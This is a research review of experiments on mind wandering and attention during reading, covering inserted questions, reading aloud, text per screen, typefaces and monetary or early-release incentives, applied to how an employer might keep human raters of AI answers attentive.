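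A few researchers have recorded readers' eye movements, with contradictory results. In a 1979 experiment by Rothkopf and Billington, readers who had seen prequestions spent longer than others on the lines that answered them, and the researchers inferred that the questions had drawn attention to those lines. In three later studies, readers who had seen prequestions spent less time on the relevant lines. The researchers who ran those studies also took their results as support for the attention account, arguing that the questions had made reading more efficient. St. Hilaire and colleagues object that a theory that fits both results can't be tested. Time spent looking at a line is also an ambiguous measure of mindless reading, since a reader can stare at a sentence while thinking about something else.

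The memory tests are too insensitive to show whether prequestions improve attention in general, so the lack of a gain on unquestioned material does not rule this out. Suppose prequestions reduced mind wandering in text by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly what quizzes seem to achieve in lectures. If the correlation of −0.21 between mind wandering and reading comprehension were entirely causal, scores would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.21). The estimate for unquestioned material in text is about zero, but its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.09, so the true effect could well be 0.06. Readers may also become more attentive overall but use most of the extra attention to look for answers.

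There is better evidence that prequestions make people selective. St. Hilaire and Carpenter (2020) had people take notes on a video lecture after seeing prequestions. The prequestions improved memory only for the answers that people had written down. On questioned facts missing from their notes, people scored about the same as those who had seen no prequestions. It is hard to tell why prequestions have this effect. People may remember the questions and recognise the answers, or the questions may make them curious. St. Hilaire and colleagues derived predictions about questioned material from each explanation. The data clearly supported only one prediction, that guessing the answers should work better than reading the questions, which follows from both explanations.

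Selective reading can help a rater find some errors but miss others. In the medicine example, a prequestion about the maximum dose might send the rater straight to the second paragraph. The rater would then be more likely to notice a wrong dose there, but might skim the contradictory advice about aspirin further down. An employer could write questions about the passages with errors only if it already knew where they were, and it would then have little need for a rater to find them.

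### Typing an answer, thinking of one or reading a statement

For questioned material, the largest difference St. Hilaire and colleagues found was between guessing answers (g = 0.65) and only reading the questions (g = 0.22). The effort of producing an answer may explain this difference, or people who don't have to respond may barely look at the questions.

Rivers, Berdelis and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Does Covert Prequestioning Enhance Learning?* Their group includes Steven Pan, who led the experiments on pretests before lectures. Students read two texts of about 1,100 words, one about Saturn and one about Yellowstone National Park. They saw ten short-answer questions before one text and none before the other. Some typed their answers and others only thought of them. After each text they played Tetris for five minutes and then took a multiple-choice test. Half of its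 questions repeated the prequestions, and half covered different facts on the same topics.

In the first experiment, with 165 students, typing had no reliable advantage over thinking. In the second, with 315 students, Rivers and colleagues added a group who read statements of what they were about to learn. For the question of which planet lacks an internal magnetic field, for example, this group read that they would learn "The planet that lacks an internal magnetic field."

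| Activity before reading | Repeated questions | Related questions | Text with no activity | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing an answer | 62% | 53% | 49% | 15 |
| Thinking of an answer | 57% | 48% | 43% | 9 |
| Reading a statement | 57% | 48% | 46% | 8 |

On repeated questions, all three groups scored 11 to 14 percentage points higher than on the text they had read with no activity beforehand. The typing group had the highest scores, but it also did best on the text without prequestions, so typing probably wasn't the reason. Gains on related questions were small, and in the statements group the gain could easily have been due to chance.

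The students' own accounts suggest why guessing made so little difference. Those who typed their answers got only about 5% right. When Rivers and colleagues asked them afterwards what they had done with each question, they most often said they had read it without thinking of anything, or had thought they didn't know. Students in the other two groups most often said they had tried to memorise the question or statement. All three groups may therefore have used the items mainly as a list of things to look for.

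Other experiments have found that questions help more than statements. Rivers and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schweppe and colleagues in which prequestions outperformed learning objectives by 0.26 to 0.37 standard deviations, but only for the information the prequestions covered. A 2020 experiment found a much larger advantage of 0.84 standard deviations. The second experiment by Rivers and colleagues made students look at each statement for at least five seconds, which may have narrowed the gap between statements and questions. Statements would probably help less if raters could click past them immediately.

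Students spent an average of 281 seconds reading each text. The activities added between 28% and 55% to that time, with ten statements taking about 79 seconds and ten typed answers about 154. Students got no extra time with the text they read without an activity, so part of the benefit could have come from spending longer on the topic. An employer who wanted raters to check a particular point would lose little by telling them about it in a statement, which would take less time than having them type guesses.

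### What the questions ask

Questions for raters should ideally improve reading beyond the facts they ask about. Hamaker found that higher-order questions, which require more than finding a stated fact, did this better than factual ones. They raised scores on higher-order test questions, including those about unrelated material, and possibly on unrelated factual questions.

The prequestion studies are less encouraging. On questioned material, St. Hilaire and colleagues found a gain of 0.58 for factual questions and 0.28 for conceptual ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On unquestioned material, neither type helped noticeably (0.03 and 0.07). A conceptual question asked beforehand may be too hard to use as a guide, because the text does not state the answer, so the reader cannot recognise it on sight. A reader who gets the question after the passage at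 least has the material needed to work out the answer. Hamaker's review covered postquestions as well as prequestions, which may be why its results for higher-order questions were better.

The wording of the questions may matter too. St. Hilaire and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Bull and Dizney with material on the history of education. Some readers got a plain question about why the Balinese sent their daughters to train as teachers. Others got a version that made this a puzzle by noting that people generally think of teachers as middle class, then asking why it was the high-caste Balinese who sent their daughters. Only the puzzle questions improved learning, presumably because they made readers more curious about the answer. But an AI's answer to a tax query may not contain many such puzzles.

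Questions can also interfere with understanding, especially for people reading in a foreign language. Sun, Zhou and Tang (2024), in *Effects of Adjunct Questions on L2 Reading Comprehension*, gave 144 Chinese students an English text, either a story about a family trip or an explanation of a psychological theory. Some students had "what" questions in the middle and at the end, some had "why" questions, and some had none. Only "why" questions in the story improved comprehension significantly. With 21 to 28 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

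Sun and colleagues also describe an experiment in which learners of Spanish had to stop reading and write answers in Spanish. "What" questions did not improve their multiple-choice scores and reduced how much of both texts they could recall in writing. "Why" questions also reduced recall. Sun and colleagues attribute a similar result in another study to readers concentrating on the information they needed for their written answers and losing track of the text as a whole. An employer whose raters work in a second language would have reason to ask few questions and require only short answers.

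Questions that make a rater compare different parts of the answer are the most promising for catching contradictions. "Does the advice about aspirin stay the same throughout?" is more useful than "What is the maximum daily dose?" because the rater can't answer it from one paragraph, but it also comes close to pointing out the error. The more general "Do any two paragraphs disagree?" would work for any answer, though it is really an instruction to check for consistency.

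### Where to put questions, and how many

A reader who knows the question in advance can look for the answer and ignore the rest. A question that comes afterwards can't affect the first reading of the passage it covers, but it may make the reader more careful with the next one. According to Matuschak's notes, Anderson and Biddle's 1975 review, *On Asking People Questions about What They are Reading*, concluded that questions after each section consistently work better than questions before it. Together with Rothkopf's and Hamaker's results, this makes postquestions the better choice if the aim is to improve reading of the whole text.

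Anderson and Biddle also thought that questions worked better the closer they were to the relevant passage. Hamaker, drawing on more studies, found that the average distance made no difference, and neither did letting readers look back at the text while answering. A rating interface could therefore leave the answer on the screen while the rater responds to a question. A rater who looks something up will also reread part of the answer, which is useful.

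Frequent questions seem more likely to catch a lapse early, but most experiments on frequency have measured later memory, where the advantage is small. Don, Boustani and colleagues (2024), in *A Grain of Truth in the Grain Size Effect*, combined 19 studies and found that tests after each section improved final scores by g = 0.25 compared with one large test at the end. But their own five experiments used word lists and word pairs, and earlier experiments with texts had mostly found no difference.

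In the first of those, from 1984, students read a 1,700-word history text made up of twelve unrelated paragraphs. One group answered a question after each paragraph and another answered all twelve at the end. Two weeks later, the two groups did equally well, and both remembered more of the questioned facts than people who had answered no questions. Don and colleagues suggest that frequent interruptions may stop readers from connecting the parts of a text, which could cancel out the other benefits. That would matter more for raters than for people learning separate facts. A question at the end of an answer, however, comes too late to keep the rater's attention on the middle, though it could still prompt the rater to reread before scoring.

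The benefit of prequestions doesn't seem to wear off quickly when they are repeated. In *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2025), students studied four passages of about 140 words each. Half guessed the answers to seven questions before each passage, then studied it for 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The others studied it for 3 minutes and 30 seconds, so total time was equal. In one experiment, the passages were about the Big Bang, and the next day students who had guessed remembered 35% of the answers, compared with 21% for the others. In the other, the passages covered four unrelated topics, and the figures were 63% and 49%. In both experiments, the gain was at least as large for the last two passages as for the first two.

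Kliegl and Bäuml tested only the material their questions covered, so their results don't show whether students paid less attention to the rest. Both groups also had enough time to read each passage several times, so the extra 70 seconds of study may not have helped the group without questions much. The schedule would be far too slow for rating, because seven questions per 140 words comes to fifty questions for a 1,000-word answer, or more than eight minutes of guessing at ten seconds each.

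Each question might help nearly as much when there are fewer of them. In prequestion studies that used between one and 41 questions, St. Hilaire and colleagues found no sign that the number of questions changed the size of the gain on questioned or unquestioned material. The same may not be true of postquestions, because Hamaker found that the density of adjunct questions made a difference.

### Telling readers the correct answers

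Rothkopf's results suggest that showing readers the correct answer after they respond teaches them that answer. Its effect on the rest of their reading is less certain. In his experiment, students who saw the answers did somewhat better than the control group on the other details, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Matuschak thinks the effect was probably real, but that a group of 21 was too small to show it. Anderson and Biddle concluded that feedback usually, but not always, improves scores on new questions.

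A reader who expects to see the answer also has less reason to go back and find it. That may be why the students who saw the answers in Rothkopf's experiment read faster than those who didn't. Raters have a further problem, because the text they are reading may be wrong. If the interface asks for the maximum dose and then confirms the figure given in the AI's answer, the rater may conclude that the figure is true. It would be safer to highlight the sentence with the figure and let the rater judge it.

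### Long and difficult texts

Many of the texts in these experiments were short or full of separate facts, whereas a long AI answer may contain an argument whose steps depend on one another. The closest evidence comes from research on retrieval practice (recalling material after studying it), and the results conflict. Redifer and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from retrieval practice with a long, demanding text. In *The influence of working memory capacity and material complexity*, practice tests on complex material helped only people with higher working memory capacity, who can keep more information in mind at once, while tests on simple material helped only people with lower capacity.

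However, *The testing effect occurs with both simple and complex text material*, by Ende, Shylivska and colleagues, repeated the key conditions of a 2015 study by de Jonge and colleagues and found a benefit with both kinds of text. In a review, Karpicke (2025) also concludes that retrieval practice helps people learn complex material, including on tests of meaningful learning. He adds that it tends to help most when people can recall the material with relatively little prompting. A difficult text makes that less likely, which might explain some of the failures.

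The type of reader may also matter. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* (2026) reports that retrieval practice failed to improve learning among people recruited on Prolific, so results from students may not hold for people doing paid work online. However, the online quizzes that Assadipour and colleagues added to lectures did work, and most of their participants also came from Prolific.

Retrieval practice may improve memory for a text without improving understanding of it. Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, a newsletter on learning research, describes a classroom study from a dissertation by Fieke Ophuis-Cox. Dutch pupils in fifth and sixth grade studied informational texts by recalling, summarising or restudying them. Those who practised recall remembered the most, but they understood the texts no better than those who restudied. Pupils who wrote summaries understood the texts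 best. If adult raters respond similarly, asking them to summarise an answer in a sentence or two before scoring it may be more useful than asking them for facts from it.

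## Comparisons of reading aloud, silent reading and shorter screens

Someone has to write inserted questions, and readers have to stop to answer them. Reading aloud and showing less text per screen require neither, so an employer could use them with any answer that raters read. However, experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reading aloud reduces mind wandering. The evidence for both remedies is strongest when the same people read some texts with the remedy and some without it, but raters who always used one would not have that contrast.

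### Reading aloud and mind wandering

*The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013) reports an experiment run twice at the University of Waterloo in Canada, with 106 students and then with 105. Each student read one excerpt from a popular science book by Bill Bryson silently, read another aloud and listened to a recording of Bryson reading a third. Each excerpt was about 1,800 words long. The computer prompted students up to ten times per excerpt to report whether their minds had been wandering.

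Students' minds wandered at 51% of the probes when they listened, 36% when they read silently and roughly 24% when they read aloud. The difference between silent reading and reading aloud was about 10 percentage points in the first sample and 14 in the second. But on ten true-or-false questions about each excerpt, students scored only two or three points higher after reading aloud than after reading silently, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. They didn't find the excerpts more interesting either.

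The extra attention may have helped even though the difference in scores was small. If students varied as much as in the lecture experiments, mind wandering fell by about half a standard deviation. A drop of that size would raise scores by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little for samples of this size to detect reliably.

Listening led to the worst scores and the most mind wandering, which is a reason not to play answers to raters as audio. However, the students had only a blank screen to look at while they listened, and listening while following the text might work better.

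Varao Sousa and colleagues suggest two reasons why reading aloud might hold attention. It adds work for the mouth and voice, and people's minds generally wander less during harder tasks. It could also warn readers when something is wrong, because they will notice if they fall silent. The second explanation requires the voice to stop when attention lapses.

An experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that people often keep reading aloud while their minds wander. Seventy-four people read a Sherlock Holmes story of about 5,000 words, half aloud and half silently. Those reading aloud reported mind wandering at 32% of the probes, compared with 21% for the silent readers (d = 0.52), the opposite of the Waterloo result. The people reading aloud spoke slightly louder and varied their volume less when their minds wandered, but their pitch didn't change. The researchers then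 played recordings of two of these readers to 26 listeners, who judged at each probe whether the reader's mind was wandering. The listeners were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An employer would therefore learn little about whether raters were following a text by listening to recordings of them reading it aloud.

Speaking may also make lapses harder to notice. The Santa Barbara researchers suggest that speaking occupies the inner voice people use to remind themselves to concentrate, or that hearing their own voices makes readers self-conscious and starts them thinking about themselves. They didn't test either idea.

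Varao Sousa and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting results. The Santa Barbara readers saw one sentence at a time and had to press a key for the next, which may have broken the rhythm of their speech and left gaps for other thoughts. Each of them also read either aloud or silently, whereas each Waterloo student did both. Varao Sousa and colleagues also analyzed only the first excerpt each student encountered, so that they were comparing separate groups. In that analysis, the advantage of reading aloud was no longer statistically significant in either sample.

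That check left only about 35 readers per group, so a true difference of 12 points would have had roughly an even chance of going undetected in each sample. Still, a rater who read every answer aloud would be more like the Santa Barbara readers than the Waterloo students. Each result comes from a single laboratory, so it is unclear whether reading aloud would reduce raters' mind wandering.

### Memory for the wording and comprehension

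There is better evidence that reading aloud improves memory. Psychologists call this the production effect, and most research on it has used lists of words. *Production benefits learning* (Ozubko, Hourihan and MacLeod, 2012) extended the research to text. People who read some paragraphs aloud and others silently did better on a fill-in-the-blanks test of the ones they had read aloud.

Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, tested whether reading aloud improves more than memory for the wording. In four experiments, people read some short passages aloud and others silently, and answered multiple-choice questions after each one. Memory questions asked about something the passage stated, such as why children in simple societies need to learn (to survive). Comprehension questions required readers to go beyond what was stated, for example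 by recognising that a paragraph made its point through contrast. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | People | Memory: aloud | Memory: silent | Comprehension: aloud | Comprehension: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, laboratory | 47 | 81% | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 2, online | 64 | 81% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| 3, online | 151 | 85% | 81% | 87% | 85% |
| 4, online | 131 | – | – | 54% | 52% |

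Reading aloud improved scores on memory questions in every experiment, with an effect size (d) of 0.60 in the first and 0.34 and 0.29 in the next two. On comprehension questions, there was a statistically significant gain only in the first experiment. Roberts and colleagues suspect this gain was a false positive, though they also note that an experimenter was in the room, and mild stress may have helped people concentrate. Raters who work from home are more like the people in the online experiments.

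However, reading aloud seems more likely to help comprehension a little than not at all, so "not comprehension" may be slightly too strong. All four comprehension results favoured reading aloud. Pooling them with the inverse-variance method, which Roberts and colleagues did not do, gives an average d of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.24), compared with 0.35 for the memory questions. These values use the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two conditions, so they aren't directly comparable with values from studies that compare separate groups. None of the first three experiments found a statistically significant difference between the gains on the two kinds of question.

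Roberts and colleagues attribute the memory gain to distinctiveness. Words that people have spoken stand out in memory from words they have only seen, which helps when a question closely matches the text. This explanation gives raters less reason to read aloud, because judging whether an argument holds together takes more than remembering its wording, and because no part of the text stands out if a rater reads all of it aloud. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kline in which a group that read passages entirely aloud remembered them no better than a group that read entirely silently.

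None of these experiments tested whether reading aloud helps people find errors, as many proofreaders believe it does.

### How much longer it takes

In the Santa Barbara experiment, reading aloud took about 14% longer than reading silently, with averages of 5.4 and 4.8 seconds per sentence. At that rate, an answer that takes five minutes to read silently would take about forty seconds longer to read aloud. The real difference is probably larger, because the experiment showed one sentence at a time, which slows silent readers down. In the Waterloo experiment, where people read whole pages, some silent readers finished too quickly to receive all ten probes.

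Even on the favourable Waterloo figures, reading aloud would hardly increase the amount of text a rater reads attentively per hour. Suppose a rater takes five minutes to read a 1,000-word answer silently and is attentive 64% of the time. That is about 128 words read attentively per minute. Reading aloud, with attention at 76% and 14% more time, would raise the figure to about 133. If it took more than about 19% longer, the figure would be higher for silent reading. An employer might still accept the extra time because raters would read more of each answer attentively and couldn't skim. But if the Santa Barbara result is the better guide, reading aloud would take longer and also increase mind wandering.

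Longer reading time doesn't seem to explain why reading aloud improves memory. Roberts and colleagues point to earlier work in which people remembered words they had read aloud better than words they had read silently, even when they had studied the silent words for longer.

Some people also don't read as instructed. Roberts and colleagues excluded 18 of 167 paid participants from their fourth experiment because audio recordings showed that they hadn't read a passage as instructed. In the second experiment, they excluded 36 of 114 because recordings were missing or participants had failed attention checks. An employer would probably have to record raters to be sure they were reading aloud, which would be intrusive, and impractical in a shared office.

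### Less text per screen

Interest in the amount of text per screen grew out of a 2013 experiment in which people's minds wandered more during harder passages, although minds usually wander less during harder tasks. Forrin, Risko and Smilek (2019), in *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering*, attributed part of this effect to how the text was displayed. The passages appeared one sentence at a time, and the harder ones had longer sentences, so each screen held more words.

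In a doctoral thesis that contains some of the same experiments, *How Reading Difficulty Influences Mind-Wandering*, Forrin (2016) then varied the amount of text on each screen but kept its difficulty constant. Students read encyclopedia passages of about 500 words. In an experiment with 50 students, minds wandered at 27% of the probes when each screen held a single sentence of about 12 words, and at 40% when it held about 30 words. In another with 53 students, the rates were 26% for single sentences, 33% for 30 words and 46% for full pages of about 257 words. Comprehension scores, in the same order, were 55%, 52% and 49%, and the difference between single sentences and full pages was statistically significant.

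A later experiment by Forrin, Mills and colleagues (2020), reported in *TL;DR*, found a smaller difference. 80 students read similar passages, and their minds were wandering at 31% of the probes with single sentences and 37% with longer sections (d = 0.25). Comprehension scores were 53% and 51%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Mind wandering differed much more over the session, rising from 14% during the first passage to 46% during the eighth (averaged across the two formats), after little more than twenty minutes of reading.

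Students in this experiment also said whether each lapse was deliberate. Unintentional lapses rose from 20% with single sentences to 24% with longer sections, while the increase in deliberate lapses, from 11% to 13%, was not statistically significant. Forrin and colleagues propose that a longer block of text looks like more work, so people unintentionally give it less attention. Consistent with this, students rated the passages with longer sections as harder, but they gave these ratings after reading, and those whose minds had wandered may have concluded that the text was difficult.

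The effect of shorter screens, like that of reading aloud, may depend on whether the same people see both formats. Forrin's last experiment tested this with 192 students. Students who read some passages one sentence at a time and others as full pages mind-wandered 7 percentage points more often with the full pages (d = 0.32). A group that saw only single sentences and a group that saw only full pages differed very little (d = 0.03). With about 64 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, and a direct test did not show that the two designs gave different results.

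Forrin again attributes this to distinctiveness. A full page seems long to someone who has just been reading single sentences, but readers who see only full pages get used to them. Across two of his experiments, students' minds wandered more during full pages when they also read shorter sections than when they read only full pages. Short screens may therefore look better partly because mixing them with full pages makes minds wander more on the full pages. If so, a rater who always saw one sentence at a time might gain nothing.

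Short screens add little reading time. In the 2020 experiment, students took about 3% longer with single sentences than with sections of about 30 words, or roughly ten extra seconds per 1,000 words. The 2019 paper reported a difference of about 10% compared with full pages. Key presses may account for some of the extra time, but Forrin, Risko and Smilek suggest that people may also have skimmed the longer sections.

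A bigger drawback for raters is that the students couldn't return to earlier screens in the single-sentence format. A rater who can't look back will struggle to confirm that one paragraph contradicts an earlier one, so an interface that split up a long answer would at least need to let raters return to earlier screens. All of these experiments on section length took place at Waterloo, and none measured whether readers noticed errors.

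### Hard-to-read type

Making text harder to read is an even simpler change, but the only favourable result on mind wandering is from the 2017 experiment with grey Comic Sans. *Demotivated, but still attentive* describes an attempt to repeat it at Heidelberg University. The researchers gave 151 people, nearly all of them students, a German science article of 2,780 words in black Arial, grey italic Comic Sans or a grey script that resembles ornate handwriting. Their minds wandered at 33%, 35% and 37% of the probes, respectively. The data were about 18 times as likely if the type had no effect on mind wandering as if it had one.

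Comprehension scores also differed little, at 56%, 52% and 50%, and the data again favoured no effect. But readers' average rating of how motivated they had just been, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from 4.3 with Arial to 3.9 with Comic Sans and 3.6 with the script.

The 2017 experiment recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task site, and used an easier text, so awkward type may help paid online readers but not students in a laboratory. Raters are more like the paid online readers. But the favourable result comes from a single experiment that found no gain in comprehension, as does the finding that such type lowers motivation.

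More severe interference can do harm, as visual noise did in *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Each piece of text in that experiment stayed on the screen for a fixed time, so readers couldn't slow down to cope with the noise. In the later experiment, readers moved on when they were ready, which may be why even the ornate script didn't measurably harm comprehension.

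Results for other hard-to-read typefaces are little better. Roberts and colleagues included some passages in Sans Forgetica, a typeface with gaps in its letters, designed to aid memory. People answered 76% of the questions correctly with Sans Forgetica and 77% with ordinary type. In *It's All About That Case*, Hourihan and Fawcett (2024) had people study words in normal type or in alternating capital and lowercase letters. The alternating letters made people more likely to recollect having seen a word, but reading aloud improved memory by about the same amount with either type.

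## Experiments with pay, early release and goal instructions

Rewards give people a reason to concentrate without changing the text or the screen. In one experiment, the chance to leave early reduced mind wandering almost as much as quizzes did in the lecture experiment where they worked best. Other rewards had no clear effect, and one may have backfired. Most of these experiments used recorded lectures or very dull laboratory tasks, so there is less evidence on whether rewards help people read.

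### Motivation measured and motivation changed

People who say they are motivated report less mind wandering. In *Increasing participant motivation reduces rates of intentional and unintentional mind wandering*, Seli, Schacter and colleagues (2017) describe a 2013 study that found this link during a reading-comprehension task and a later one that found it during a video lecture. In *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives*, Robison (2018) calls motivation one of the strongest predictors of both mind wandering and performance.

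These correlations don't show that a reward would help. Interest in a text may make people both motivated and attentive, and a reward won't make a dull text interesting. Researchers also often ask about motivation after the task, when people who noticed their minds wandering may conclude that they weren't trying very hard.

Even a reward that raises motivation may not improve performance. In one of Robison's experiments, students who could leave early said they were more motivated and alert than the others, but they did no better at the task. In another, feedback reduced mind wandering without clearly raising motivation. To find out whether rewards work, researchers have to offer them to only some people and compare the two groups.

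### The chance to leave early

Seli and colleagues had 101 students listen to a tone every 1.3 seconds and press a key in time with it. Everyone expected the session to last an hour. Half also learned that they could leave after about thirty minutes, with full credit, if they were doing well enough. At eighteen probes, students said whether they had been on task, mind wandering on purpose or mind wandering by accident.

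Participants who could leave early reported mind wandering at 49% of the probes, compared with 67% for the others. The published averages imply a d of about 1.0. Deliberate mind wandering fell from 26% to 16% and accidental mind wandering from 42% to 33%, so a reward can apparently reduce accidental lapses as well as deliberate ones. Seli and colleagues suggest that motivation focuses attention more firmly on the task, which leaves less opportunity for other thoughts to intrude.

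Students who wanted to leave had a reason to underreport their mind wandering. The researchers told them that only their performance counted, and asked both groups for honest answers. Those who could leave early also tapped more steadily and missed 1% of the tones, compared with 3% for the others, which suggests that the improvement was real. But the fall in mind wandering didn't statistically account for the steadier tapping, so the reward may also have improved performance in some other way.

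Robison got a less encouraging result. In this experiment, 111 students watched a row of zeros on a screen and pressed a key as soon as it started counting up. All of them had a target, which was to keep their average reaction time below 300 milliseconds. One group could earn $10 by reaching it, another could leave after half an hour instead of an hour, and the third got no reward. The average times were 367, 360 and 360 milliseconds. Students' minds wandered at 28% of the probes with the cash offer, 29% with early release and 33% with no reward, differences that could easily have been due to chance. (In the abstract, Robison writes that the early-release group mind-wandered less, but the statistical test in the thesis doesn't support this.)

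The difficulty of the target may explain the failure. Only about one person in ten had met it in earlier research, and even the fastest fifth of these students' responses averaged 296 milliseconds. Students saw after each block of trials whether they were on pace, so most probably realised early that they wouldn't get the reward. Seli and colleagues, by contrast, never told students how they were doing, and the secret standard for leaving early was responding to at least one of 900 tones. If an employer offers a bonus for 95% accuracy and shows raters a running score, those at 85% may stop trying.

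In the doctoral thesis *Understanding How Motivation Impacts Learning through Mind Wandering*, Pachai (2019) tested an offer of early release on 43 students who watched a 25-minute lecture. Half were told that the test afterwards had forty questions, but that they could leave after twenty if they got at least fourteen right. The others expected twenty questions. Students' minds wandered at 53% of the probes with the offer and 41% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Test scores were similar.

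Pachai suspects the offer made students anxious. They expected a test twice as long as the other group's, so the reward only spared them extra work. An employer would risk the same reaction if it raised raters' daily quota of answers and then excused the accurate ones from the increase.

### Payment for correct answers

Pachai also tested payment in three experiments, offering half the students in each 50 cents for every correct answer on a twenty-question test after a lecture. In the first, with 77 students, those who expected payment reported less deliberate mind wandering (d of about 0.55, calculated from the published t statistic). But they reported slightly more accidental mind wandering, and the overall rates did not differ significantly. The money may have discouraged students from tuning out on purpose, or it may have made them less willing to admit it.

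In the second experiment, with 59 students, mind wandering was lower overall with payment (35%) than without (48%). When the students returned a day or two later for another lecture, this time without payment, the difference in mind wandering was no longer significant. But those who had earned money the first time scored 62% on the new test, compared with 46% for the others. This gap is hard to interpret because the two groups had scored about the same when money was on offer. The published statistics imply that the analysis of test scores covered only 38 students.

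The third experiment, with 95 students, found no overall effect of payment on mind wandering. Pachai then divided the students by mood. Among the third with the most negative feelings, minds wandered at 36% of the probes with payment and 54% without. Among the third with the fewest negative feelings, accidental mind wandering was more common with payment (30%) than without (16%). But students filled in the mood questionnaire after the lecture, so their answers may partly reflect how the lecture had gone, and I would not base a bonus scheme on this result.

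The table shows the overall rates of mind wandering in the experiments with early release or money. It leaves out Pachai's first and third experiments with money, which found no significant overall difference.

| Reward | Task | People | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release (Seli and colleagues) | Tapping to tones | 101 | 67% | 49% |
| Early release (Robison) | Reacting to a counter | 73 | 33% | 29% |
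| $10 for meeting a target (Robison) | Reacting to a counter | 75 | 33% | 28% |
| Stopping the test early (Pachai) | Lecture | 43 | 41% | 53% |
| $0.50 per correct answer (Pachai, second experiment) | Lecture | 59 | 48% | 35% |

Pachai treated quizzes as another way to motivate students, and tested them in live psychology lectures with 1,515 students. Depending on the week, the lecturers asked two questions during the lecture, two at the end, or none. Accidental mind wandering was 19% with no questions, 17% with questions during the lecture and 16% with questions at the end. In the same order, deliberate mind wandering was 14%, 17% and 14%, so the total was 33%, 34% and 30%. Only questions at the end reduced the total, although Pachai concludes that quizzes reduced mind wandering at either point in the lecture.

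The questions may have caused the extra deliberate lapses by prompting students to think back over the lecture, as they did in the second experiment by Jing and colleagues. This is a guess, because Pachai's probes didn't record what students were thinking about. Students who reported more mind wandering, whether deliberate or accidental, did slightly worse in the course.

### When money improves learning

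None of Pachai's experiments found that money improved test scores while it was on offer. Schwab and Somerville (2022), in *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, also offered 50 cents per correct answer on quizzes about four short educational videos. Among 106 people, those who could earn money averaged 23.70 correct answers out of 32, and those who couldn't averaged 23.66.

In a second experiment, 50 people each watched two videos with money at stake and two without. This time they got 77% of the questions right for the paid videos and 73% for the unpaid ones. They also spent longer on each paid question, about 16 seconds compared with 14. A week later, they still did better on new questions about the paid videos, scoring 64% compared with 59% for the unpaid ones.

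As with reading aloud and short screens, the benefit appeared when the same people experienced both conditions. Schwab and Somerville think that people need an unpaid task for comparison before a payment seems valuable. Alternatively, people may have made less effort with the unpaid videos because they knew that other videos paid. Schwab and Somerville doubt this because the difference lasted a week, but people who had watched the unpaid videos less attentively would also have remembered less of them a week later. If an employer offered bonuses for only some answers, raters might neglect the rest.

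How an employer spreads a bonus over a session could matter too. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) had people press a key for every picture of a city and hold back for the occasional picture of a mountain. Each person started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed the key for a mountain. In the other, only a single mountain with a green border counted, and they lost the whole $18 if they pressed the key for it. People didn't know when it would appear, and it always came after ten minutes.

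When people faced small losses, their performance declined over the ten minutes as usual. With one large loss ahead, it declined less, especially among people who had already done the small-loss version. Esterman and colleagues had earlier found that rewards of money or time improved overall performance, but it still fell over the session. Their explanation is that with small gains or losses, less and less remains at stake as the end approaches.

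An item with a known answer, placed at an unpredictable point in a rating session, could similarly keep the stakes high. It might work better, because raters wouldn't know which item had counted, whereas the green border showed people that the danger had passed. But taking away a whole bonus for one mistake would be harsh, and a single item is a poor measure of how carefully someone has worked. The experiment didn't involve reading or thought probes.

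### Rewards for reading

The closest large experiment on reading is *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance* (Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto, 2011). Students in their final year of school took the reading test from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test whose results have no consequences for them. The sample was 2,600 students from 59 schools in seven states, according to a summary from the Fordham Institute. Education Week (2010) reports that one group received $20 at the start. Another received $5 at the start and could earn $30 more by correctly answering two questions that the researchers picked at random. Both groups did better than an unpaid third group.

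The $20 helped even though students kept it no matter how badly they did. They may have felt they owed the researchers some effort in return. A rater's ordinary wage is less likely to have this effect because it isn't a surprise. The test also doesn't show whether students read more attentively or just tried harder on the questions.

Payments have often failed on other school tests. In *Final report of experimental studies on motivation and NAEP test performance*, O'Neil, Sugrue and colleagues (1997) found few significant benefits from trying to motivate students, except among eighth graders who earned money for correct answers. Schwab and Somerville describe another study in which students in their final year did no better when offered $10 for each correct answer. So the size of the payment doesn't explain why the NAEP reading experiment succeeded.

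How soon people get the money may be part of the explanation. Schwab and Somerville also describe experiments with more than 6,000 pupils near Chicago. Rewards for improvement raised test scores if pupils got them straight after the test, but had no significant effect if pupils had to wait a month. If raters respond similarly, a bonus at the end of each session would work better than one added to their monthly pay.

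In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 US adults, taking part online at home, instructions for three tasks. Of these, 2,000 had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the money they earned in the tasks, and the rest could not earn any. The chance of real money increased the time people spent on each word of the instructions by 32% to 49%, depending on the task. In one task, people who could earn money read about 141 words per minute, compared with about 208 for those who could not.

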